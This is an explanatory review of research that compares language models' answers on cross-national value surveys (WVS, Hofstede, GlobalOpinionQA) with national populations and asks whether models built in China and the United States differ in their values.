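# Do language models built in different countries hold different values? The evidence from cross-national value surveys

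## How a model's answers are compared with national surveys, and what the first studies found

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. In the early 2020s, researchers began asking these models questions that pollsters ask people around the world, such as how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and how much they would want a boss to consult them. The researchers compare the answers with national averages to see which countries a model most resembles. This work led to the question of whether models built in different countries answer differently, so that an American model and a Chinese model could be said to hold different values. "Values" here means only a consistent tendency to choose some survey answers over others.

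People in every region use these models, but the text they are trained on comes from a narrower set of places. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, had no internet access in 2023, and adds that English far outweighs every other language in language technology. A model trained on such text might lean towards the values of the people who wrote it, and pass that bias on to users who draft emails and essays with its help. Some countries have started to build their own models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Swedish version of GPT from the organisation AI Sweden and a Japanese government project to build a local ChatGPT. These projects can correct cultural bias only if something about building a model locally changes its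 answers.

### The surveys

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981. Most studies here use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, and the samples represent all adults in a country. According to the WVS documentation, every country in a wave must use the common questionnaire and may leave out at most 12 questions. National teams translate the questionnaire, and in many cases someone else translates it back into English as a check. The European Values Study shares many questions with the WVS, and researchers call the two together the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

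The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel picked ten of these questions to draw a cultural map. The ten cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two short indices of political priorities and personal autonomy. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combinations of answers on which people differ most. One axis of the map runs from survival values (economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (tolerance, well-being, a say in decisions), and the other runs from traditional to secular values. In Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, the two axes capture 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so two countries can be close together on the map and still differ considerably in their answers.

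The AI company Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for testing models, with the paper *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Of these questions, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from WVS wave 7.

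The other common instrument is older and comes from business research. Between 1967 and 1972, the computer company IBM surveyed its employees in dozens of countries, and the Dutch scholar Geert Hofstede later used their answers to describe national cultures. His scheme now has six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Researchers measure them with a 24-question survey, the Values Survey Module, whose current version dates from 2013. Researchers studying language models can easily misread the survey's scores.

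### Hofstede's arbitrary constant

Four questions go into each dimension. Power distance measures how far people with little power in a society expect inequality of power and put up with it, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reproduces its formula from the 2013 manual:

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

Each $m$ is the average answer to one question on a scale from 1 to 5. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), the scale for questions about an ideal job runs from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, of very little or no importance. Question 7 is about being consulted by one's boss, and question 2 is about having a boss one can respect. Question 20 is about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 is about whether firms should avoid giving anyone two bosses. A population scores high if its people care little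 about being consulted, want a boss they can respect, say subordinates are often afraid to contradict the boss, and oppose having two bosses.

The researcher chooses the value of $C$. Suppose a model's averages on questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2, 1, 3 and 4 (invented figures). The formula gives 35 − 25 + $C$, or 10 + $C$. Hofstede's published power distance scores are 40 for the United States and 95 for Saudi Arabia. If $C$ is 0, the model scores 10 and looks closer to the United States, but if $C$ is 70, the same answers give a score of 80 and the model looks closer to Saudi Arabia.

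*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets the constant to 0. *CulFiT* (2025) notes that the constant can be used to fit scores to a range of 0 to 100 or to tie new data to Hofstede's old data. It then scores models by their straight-line distance from the published country profiles, which depends on the constants chosen. Differences between countries are safer to use because, as Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) point out in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, the constant is the same for both countries and cancels out.

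A fair comparison requires matched samples as well as cancelling the constant. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede insisted that users compare only samples of people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He gave the example of a study of 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. The researchers were surprised that the students' scores differed from those of the Arab IBM employees of around 1970. Hofstede replied that students and IBM staff are different populations, so only a match would have been surprising. New samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, he said, but nobody should expect them to reproduce his scores. The same rule applies on his website, where *Dimension data matrix*, the page with the published scores, lists Nepal and Sri Lanka separately and gives too little comparison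 with reference countries as a typical reason.

A language model has no occupation, age or employer, so it cannot be matched with a sample of IBM staff. Comparing its raw score with a published country score therefore means very little. It is fair, at least arithmetically, to compare two models that answer the same questions under the same prompts, or to compare one model's answers as a Saudi with its answers as an American.

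The human scores are unreliable too. *Calibrated to Whom?* lists two published Saudi profiles, one with power distance at 95 and indulgence at 52, the other with 72 and 14. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) gave three of the 2013 scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries and correlated the resulting country scores with the published ones. The correlations were 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Most of the respondents were students, but that probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because the same samples reproduced the WVS's country differences in autonomy values fairly well, at 0.65. Results that depend on Hofstede's survey therefore deserve less weight than results from the WVS. The three studies that founded the field all relied on public-opinion surveys rather than Hofstede's.

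### Correlating a model with a nation

Atari and colleagues, a group centered on Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, put the WVS wave 7 questions to GPT through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs query the model. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. The researchers therefore collected 1,000 responses per question, roughly the size of a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

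For each nation, Atari and colleagues correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The more culturally distant a nation was from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble those of its people (r = −.70). Atari and colleagues describe the nations closest to the United States on this measure as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), the populations that psychology has mostly studied.

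They also compared GPT's resemblance to each nation with that nation's level of development. The resemblance correlates at .85 with the UN's Human Development Index, at .85 with (logged) income per person and at .69 with internet use. They reasonably read these results as further support, but the results also make it less clear what the −.70 correlation measures. Countries that are culturally close to the United States also tend to be rich and have high internet use, and it is hard to separate these factors with only a few dozen data points.

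Across all the variables, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. But when Atari and colleagues condensed the variables into 20 components, GPT was an outlier among the human populations on two of the first four. Its answers therefore shouldn't be treated as those of an average American, even though the countries closest to it were mostly Western.

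GPT also resembled people in WEIRD societies on two psychology tasks. In one, it had to say which two of three things belong together. Given shampoo, hair and beard, people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard (same category), while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo (used together). GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ways "an average person" might complete the phrase "I am". It listed personal traits more than family and social roles, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do, although most people live elsewhere.

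### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Averages hide disagreement. A country split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement has the same average as a country of fence-sitters. Durmus and colleagues, working at Anthropic on one of the company's own models, kept the spread. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option and compared it with the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. Their similarity score between model $m$ and country $c$, averaged over $n$ questions, is

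$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Bigl(1 - \text{JSD}\bigl(P_m(q),\, P_c(q)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$, one takes their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$, measures how far each lies from it, averages the two figures and takes the square root:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

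With base-2 logarithms the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and similarity runs the other way.

One question in the dataset offers a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we count everyone else as choosing democracy, the midpoint between the model and the Americans has about 21% on the economy. The model's divergence from that midpoint is 0.267 and the Americans' is 0.145. The similarity is one minus the square root of their mean (0.206), or about 0.55. The same steps give about 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. This simplification ignores anyone who gave neither answer, but it shows how the score falls as the gap between the model's answer and a country's widens.

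On this question the model's answers are much closer to Americans' than to Russians', but Americans and Russians are more similar to each other (0.63 by the same calculation) than the model is to either. A ranking of countries would hide this. The gap arises because people are divided over democracy and prosperity, while the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Durmus and colleagues found this pattern on a number of questions, and they note that models trained on human ratings tend to concentrate their probability in this way. The score penalises that concentration as well as real differences of opinion, which may be part of why GPT was also an outlier in the Harvard data.

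Across the whole dataset, the model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training data was mostly in English and the feedback came mostly from North Americans. Some of the written principles used in training encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but evidently did not remove this lean. The researchers were surprised that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This weakly suggests that the lean comes from the text the model was first trained on.

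The researchers then tried two ways of shifting the model's answers. One was to name a country in the question ("How would someone from Russia respond to this question?"). This made the answers most similar to those of that country, but partly because the model caricatured its views. About 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, almost the same share as in the United States, and 42.1% say it is acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model put 73.9% on unacceptable and 0.5% on acceptable.

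Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had much less effect. The model translated them itself, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. Even in Russian, its answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Tao and colleagues cite similar earlier evidence from 14 countries and languages.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

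Tao and colleagues used far fewer questions, only the ten behind the cultural map, but covered more of the world, with 107 countries and territories. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. Their prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, and nine other versions used phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen" instead. They tested GPT-3 with only the first wording because OpenAI withdrew it before the tests were complete. They set the randomness to zero and took the most likely answer, whereas Atari and colleagues had sampled many answers.

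They standardised each answer against the human data, applied the weights used to place countries on the map, and averaged the results over the ten wordings. This gives each model one point on the map, and the score is the straight-line distance between that point and a country's.

GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from those of Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but their positions on the traditional–secular axis varied, with no trend over time.

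Tao and colleagues report the three closest countries for GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the United States is not among them for any of these models. The closest are the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Andorra, Australia and New Zealand. Though Uruguay is one of the two countries closest to GPT over 262 variables, it is about 1.57 from GPT-4o on the map. Which country comes first evidently depends on the choice of questions and the version of the model, and later work has found that the wording of the prompt matters as well. Both methods still show the same broad pattern, with GPT closer to rich Western countries and further from African and Islamic ones. If a model's values simply came from its builders' country, it would be a little hard to explain why an American model is closer to Finland than to the United States.

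Persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as someone born and living in a given country, cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. They brought the model closer to 71% of countries and territories, and Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But they moved the model away from several countries it had matched by default. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48. Taiwan, never a close match, went from 2.40 to 3.94. Because the model matched Finland when answering as an average human but not when answering as a Finn, the original match is very unlikely to have come from knowledge of Finland. The 0.20 shows only that the model's default position is close to Finland's on two axes.

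### Only American models

Tao and colleagues offer three possible causes for the lean towards self-expression: English prompts, a skewed body of training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Neither their data nor the data from the other two studies can separate these causes. All three studies tested models from American companies (Atari and colleagues used one from OpenAI, Durmus and colleagues one from Anthropic), so they cannot show whether a model's country of origin matters. GPT's Western lean could come from its American developers, or from learning from much the same internet as large models built elsewhere. Separating these explanations requires testing models from other countries on the same questions with the same prompts. Later studies did this, and several found the Western lean in models from outside the United States too.

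## The view that models lean Western wherever they are built

On this view, a model's country of origin has little effect on its answers, and models from China or France lean towards the same few rich countries as American ones do. China is the most useful test case because Chinese and American people answer many survey questions quite differently, and because the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values. If Chinese models lean Western anyway, an American development team can't be the whole explanation for the lean.

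### Ten Chinese and ten American models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies (including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and Moonshot's Kimi) with ten from American companies (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The models answered 19 questions from WVS wave 7 on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, in which people rate how well 36 statements describe them, for example that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

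The researchers asked every question in both English and Chinese. They told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or left nationality out. They ran each combination 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared these averages with the WVS answers of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans, and with the moral questionnaire answers of 517 Chinese and 515 Americans.

Each set of answers is a list of 19 or 36 numbers. Haslett and colleagues standardised every list, so that its average was 0, and computed the cosine similarity between a model's list $u$ and each individual respondent's list $v$:

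$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

For lists standardised in this way, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the two patterns of answers match and 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores the overall level of the answers, so a model that rates every action two points more justifiable than a respondent does still scores 1. The study therefore compares which actions people and models find more or less justifiable, and gives little information about how permissive they are overall.

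Haslett and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts similarity from the respondent's nationality $N$ (½ for Chinese, −½ for American), the model's origin $O$ (coded the same way) and the product of the two:

$$\text{similarity} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 N O$$

On the WVS questions, both American and Chinese models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese respondents. A model's similarity to Chinese respondents minus its similarity to Americans is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 O$, where $O$ is −.5 for American models and .5 for Chinese models. Since $\beta_1$ was −.30 and $\beta_3$ was .03, the difference was −.315 for American models and −.285 for Chinese models. The lean towards Americans was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that origin made a difference (p > .7).

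These figures already account for language, because the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese. In a second analysis that included the personas, they measured how much each kind of match raised similarity on the WVS questions, where average similarity was .430. Matching the prompt language to the respondent's nationality added .042, matching the persona added .038, and matching the model's country of origin added .008. Language and a one-line persona therefore each raised similarity about five times as much as the model's country of origin did. Han and Liu report a similar pattern in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They put 260 WVS items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and the answers clustered more by language than by model.

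### The questions behind the lean

To find out which questions produced the lean, Haslett and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated. The WVS lean in this analysis was .278. Removing the question on homosexuality reduced it by .028, the one on parents beating children by .025, the one on casual sex by .019, and the one on claiming government benefits without being entitled to them by .018. Chinese respondents find homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models do, and find beating children and wrongly claiming benefits more justifiable. Abortion and divorce had smaller effects. The homosexuality question therefore affects the result about as much as the country where the model was made. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

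On the moral questionnaire, the care statements accounted for most of the Western lean that the researchers could trace. Removing them reduced the lean of .175 by .056, nearly a third. Americans and models rated these statements as describing them better than any others, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing the loyalty or authority statements increased the lean, so the models matched Chinese participants relatively better on those subjects.

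Five models (DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Ernie 4.5, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) dropped out of the main WVS analysis because each refused at least one question, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs. That left eight Chinese and seven American models. The missing models may well differ from the rest, since refusals depend on how a company trains its model to handle sensitive subjects. But more models answered when the prompt gave them a nationality. When Haslett and colleagues repeated the question-by-question analysis on those answers, with only three models missing, the same questions drove the lean, so refusals probably don't explain the result.

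The moral questionnaire has a more serious problem, which is that the average Chinese answer is slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen when people in one country agree with each other less than people in the other, because no single set of answers can then be very close to most of them. A model that gave the average Chinese answers would therefore look slightly American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the average Chinese answer did. The lean is real, but its raw size overstates how unlike Chinese people the models are. The WVS questions don't have this problem, because the average Chinese answer to them is closer to Chinese individuals.

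The choice of questions also limits the result. The WVS has no Chinese data for some items, including ones on security and political regimes, and the researchers used only the block on ethical norms. The study doesn't test political subjects, where one would most expect Chinese regulation to affect a model's answers.

### Western or American?

A comparison with only two countries would count a model as leaning American even if it most resembled Finns. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares ten models with people in 11 countries. Seven of the models are American and one (Mistral Large) is French, which leaves only two non-Western models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen, both Chinese. The researchers used 39 items from the WVS and 24 from Hofstede's survey, and native speakers checked the translations into ten languages. The prompts asked for a reply "from the perspective of a human" because, without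 that phrase, models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. For example, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it.

The researchers then correlated the models' answers with each country's average answers on the 23 WVS questions where answers varied enough for this. The table gives the results averaged over all ten models, first for prompts in all 11 languages and then for prompts in Chinese alone.

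| People in | Correlation, all 11 languages | Correlation, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | .75 | .81 |
| United States | .73 | .78 |
| Netherlands | .71 | .78 |
| Japan | .68 | .80 |
| Brazil | .35 | .41 |
| Russia | .32 | .38 |
| China | .28 | .38 |
| Iran | .20 | .15 |
| Turkey | .17 | .16 |
| Egypt | .14 | .12 |
| India | .10 | .06 |

When asked in Chinese, the models gave answers much closer to those of Germans than to those of Chinese people. The same four countries' answers were closest to those of every model, including the two Chinese ones. Japan is less of an exception to the Western lean than it seems, because Japanese people's answers correlate strongly with those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch. Chinese people's answers don't correlate strongly with those of any other country in the sample, so any model whose answers don't reflect a specifically Chinese outlook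 will look distant from China.

On some questions the models were much more secular or liberal than Americans. Asked to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, they put the environment first in 98% of their answers, while more than half of the Americans surveyed chose the economy. They rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.5 among Americans, 9.0 among the Dutch and 2.3 among Chinese people. About 30% of Americans named religious faith as one of the most important qualities for children to learn, but models almost never did when the prompt pointed to the United States. "Western" therefore describes the lean better than "American" does, and "secular and socially liberal" describes it better than either. This fits the earlier finding by Tao and colleagues that GPT-4o's values are closer to Finland's than to those of the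 United States.

Averages over ten models could hide a difference between the Chinese and American ones, and 11 countries is a small sample. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with 66 countries and territories on 144 WVS questions and published some results model by model. They asked each model what percentage it would give to each answer option. Their score starts at 1 and falls as more of the model's percentages would have to move, or move further along the scale, to match a country's answers. If a model puts 100% on the first of four options and a country puts 100% on the second, everything has to move one of three possible steps, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or .67. The Jensen–Shannon measure that Durmus and colleagues used would give 0, because it ignores the order of the options.

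DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the United States (.897) and Chile (.895) best and Egypt (.786) and Myanmar (.788) worst. China was among its six worst matches. Slovakia and Mongolia were among its best, which a simple Western lean does not easily explain. Liu and colleagues also computed how well the average of all human answers matches each country. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia are close to that average, closer than they are to DeepSeek-R1. Compared with the average, the model matched the United States about equally well, some developed countries better, and most other countries worse. China's score is low partly because Chinese answers differ from most other countries' in this dataset.

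### Chinese and American models side by side

In Liu and colleagues' results, Chinese models are about as close to Chinese people as American models are, which suggests that a model's origin matters little. With English prompts and no persona, the three Chinese models (Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) have an average similarity to China of .813, and the four American models average .814. With Chinese prompts, the Chinese models are slightly ahead, at .847 to .835, but the American average rises to .848 without GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four. GPT-5 is the closest match to China in both languages.

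Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, found a much stronger lean using Hofstede's survey. They tested two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models, and added up the gaps between each model's six scores and the published scores for the United States and China. In English, with no nationality in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and 298.5 from China. When they asked it in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person, it moved slightly closer to the United States (63.25). With no nationality in the prompt, only two American models were closer to China than to the United States, GPT-4 in English and GPT-4.1 in Chinese.

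These distances depend on Hofstede's arbitrary constants, which Luther and Brown set to centre the models' results on 50. A model that scored 50 on all six dimensions would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China, so the method builds in a 50-point gap in favour of the United States. DeepSeek-V3's gap of 230 points is far larger.

Comparing the models with each other avoids the problem of the constants. The two countries' published scores differ most on individualism, with the United States at 91 and China at 20. When prompted in English without a persona, the two DeepSeek models scored 96 and 104, and the four OpenAI models scored between 52 and 85. The Chinese models were therefore more individualist than the American ones, the opposite of what one would expect if models reflected the values of their home countries. This result is only weak support for the view because it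 rests on Hofstede's survey.

The newest evidence comes from The Economist, which placed 25 models on the cultural map in mid-2026. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor who wrote about the results, notes that most fall in the self-expression half, far from most countries' populations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash are close together, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are almost in the same place. But two models from the same company, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis.

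The neighbouring pairs are weaker evidence against national influence than they seem. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs, so a few Chinese and American models would probably end up side by side even if origin had a fair amount of influence. A better test would be whether models from the same country are closer on average than models from different countries. The distance between the two DeepSeek models is more informative, because it shows that one company's models can differ widely on an axis where national influence ought to keep them together.

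### Models from other regions

These studies don't cover models from enough places to show that models lean Western wherever they are built. The academic studies above cover American and Chinese models, one French model, and Aya 23, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. None of them includes Arabic models built by Gulf institutions, such as Jais, ALLaM and Fanar, or models for Southeast Asian languages, such as SEA-LION, SeaLLM and Sailor. A separate 12-model test includes AceGPT, an Arabic-oriented model, but one model is weak evidence about a region. These gaps matter because Egypt, Jordan, Libya and Myanmar are among the countries that existing models match worst, so locally built models might have the most room for improvement there.

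### Why models might converge

Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about causes, since companies don't disclose their training data. They first suggest English-heavy web text. About half the text on the internet is in English, and every developer of a large model needs as much text as possible, so Chinese and American companies probably train on much of the same material. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *LLMs and Cultural Values* offers a partial check with Meta's Llama, which officially supports Hindi and Portuguese but not Dutch or Japanese. Llama's answers are still much closer to those of people in the Netherlands and Japan than to those of Indians and Brazilians, so supporting a language evidently isn't enough to bring a model close to the people who speak it. This doesn't rule out training text as the broader explanation, because a model that learned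 its values from American and German text would also match the Dutch and Japanese.

A second possible explanation is that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this, and there are anecdotes of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4. None of these studies tested whether distillation passes values from one model to another, so this explanation for the survey answers remains conjecture. Haslett and colleagues point out that it also couldn't explain why the American models lean Western.

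The third suggestion is post-training. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the care statements measure. This would explain why care makes up so much of the lean on the moral questionnaire. It explains the WVS answers less well, unless one already accepts a liberal view of harm, for example that beating children is harmful and casual sex isn't. Tunguz attributes the distance between the two DeepSeek models to different choices in post-training, but doesn't test this. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, suggests instead that the people who make the models are progressives. For this to explain the Chinese results, Chinese developers would have to share that outlook or have borrowed it through their data and methods.

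Post-training is the only one of these causes that anyone has tested fairly directly, and only on an American model. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of post-training and saw no strong effect. Researchers could make a similar comparison for a Chinese model, because Alibaba has released versions of Qwen from before and after post-training. The training text is the more likely source of a Western lean if the earlier version already has it, and post-training is if the lean appears only in the later one. The academic studies described here tested only finished models.

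## The view that a model's country of origin shows in its values

There are good reasons to expect Chinese and American models to differ. Chinese companies probably train on more Chinese text than American companies do and hire more Chinese people to rate answers. They also work under Chinese law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the core socialist values, an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. They give developers little guidance on how models should answer questions about divorce or casual sex, so if the law affects survey answers, it should do so mainly on political subjects.

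Training a model on local text can change its answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in Nature that tested this with Meta's Llama 2, whose training data contained almost no Chinese state media. After the researchers trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

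But American companies train on Chinese text too. When the same researchers put political questions to GPT-4o and Claude Opus in both languages, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Local text may therefore make every model's answers differ by language, as well as, or instead of, making models from different countries differ.

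### Studies that find a difference

For *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025), Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues wrote 200 prompts about individualism and power distance and scored the models' answers from −2 to +2. GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and −1.05 on power distance. Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76, meaning its answers were collectivist and accepting of hierarchy. In one prompt, an engineer has to choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for her own project, while ERNIE Bot told her that the project could wait.

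These figures deserve little weight. The researchers put each prompt to each model only once, at a setting where answers vary from run to run. They compared the results with Hofstede's published national scores rather than with Chinese and American people's answers to the same prompts. Their methods section lists the Chinese model as "e.g." ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, which leaves some doubt about what they tested. Luther and Brown found the opposite for individualism, with DeepSeek's models scoring higher than OpenAI's.

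Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, used established psychological scales instead of writing their own prompts. They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, and found that both families largely reflected the norms and ways of thinking of the cultures behind their training data. Users whose cultural background matched the model's came up with more useful solutions to local problems, though not more novel ones. The match made no such difference for global problems. A field study with reports from supervisors and their subordinates gave the same results.

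In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models put values such as "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favoured values such as "Harmony". They attribute the difference to both initial training and later human feedback.

Tan tested four models from only two companies, and Fenech-Borg tested one model from each of two countries. Such studies can show that OpenAI's models differ from Baidu's, but any two companies' models are likely to differ somewhere. Asking the same models more questions makes it more certain that they differ, but no more likely that country of origin is the cause. Testing for that cause requires models from several companies in each country, and a measure of how much models from the same country differ from each other.

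### Debate statements

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) tested two models per country, which makes such a check possible. They asked each model whether it agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debate website, and converted the answers into scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. For example, the American models tended to agree that "Unpaid internships should be banned", which counts towards low power distance, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

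Their main result is that American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese differ in the same direction as the American and Chinese publics on all six dimensions. But this comparison includes only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which makes the gap look much larger than it is. The researchers then stretched the scores to a range of 0 to 100.

They also published the scores for all relevant statements in both languages. The table gives the English ones, so that language can't explain the differences.

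| Dimension | Public that scores higher | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | China | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | United States | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Masculinity | China | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | United States | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | China | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
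| Indulgence | United States | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

If we average the two models from each country, the Chinese and American averages differ in the same direction as the two publics on five of the six dimensions and show no gap on long-term orientation. This is some evidence for an effect of origin. But the largest of these gaps is about 0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, both American, differ by 0.20 to 0.91. The pattern also depends heavily on Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 differs from the American average in the expected direction on only three of the six dimensions, no better than chance. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind.

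The scoring has weaknesses too. The same four models assigned each statement to a dimension and classified what agreeing with it implied. Four people checked a sample, but they came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations.

Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more likely source of the differences, because developers could hardly deliberately bias a web-sized body of text. This argument isn't very strong for China, where censors shape the web before developers collect it.

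### Less Western, but still Western

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, used questions from WVS wave 7 instead of Hofstede's scales. They asked five models the questions in the same prompt format and, for each model, ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They then compared these rankings with rankings of how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic the countries are. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is roughly the share of country pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

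For democracy, tau was .42 for GPT-3.5, .40 for GPT-4 and .38 for Llama 3, but .30 for Qwen and for BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages. If ties are ignored, these values mean that GPT-3.5's ranking agreed with the democracy ranking on 71% of country pairs and Qwen's on 65%. For the Western category, the American models scored between .23 and .28, Qwen .14 and BLOOM .11. On wealth, Qwen was no different from the American models.

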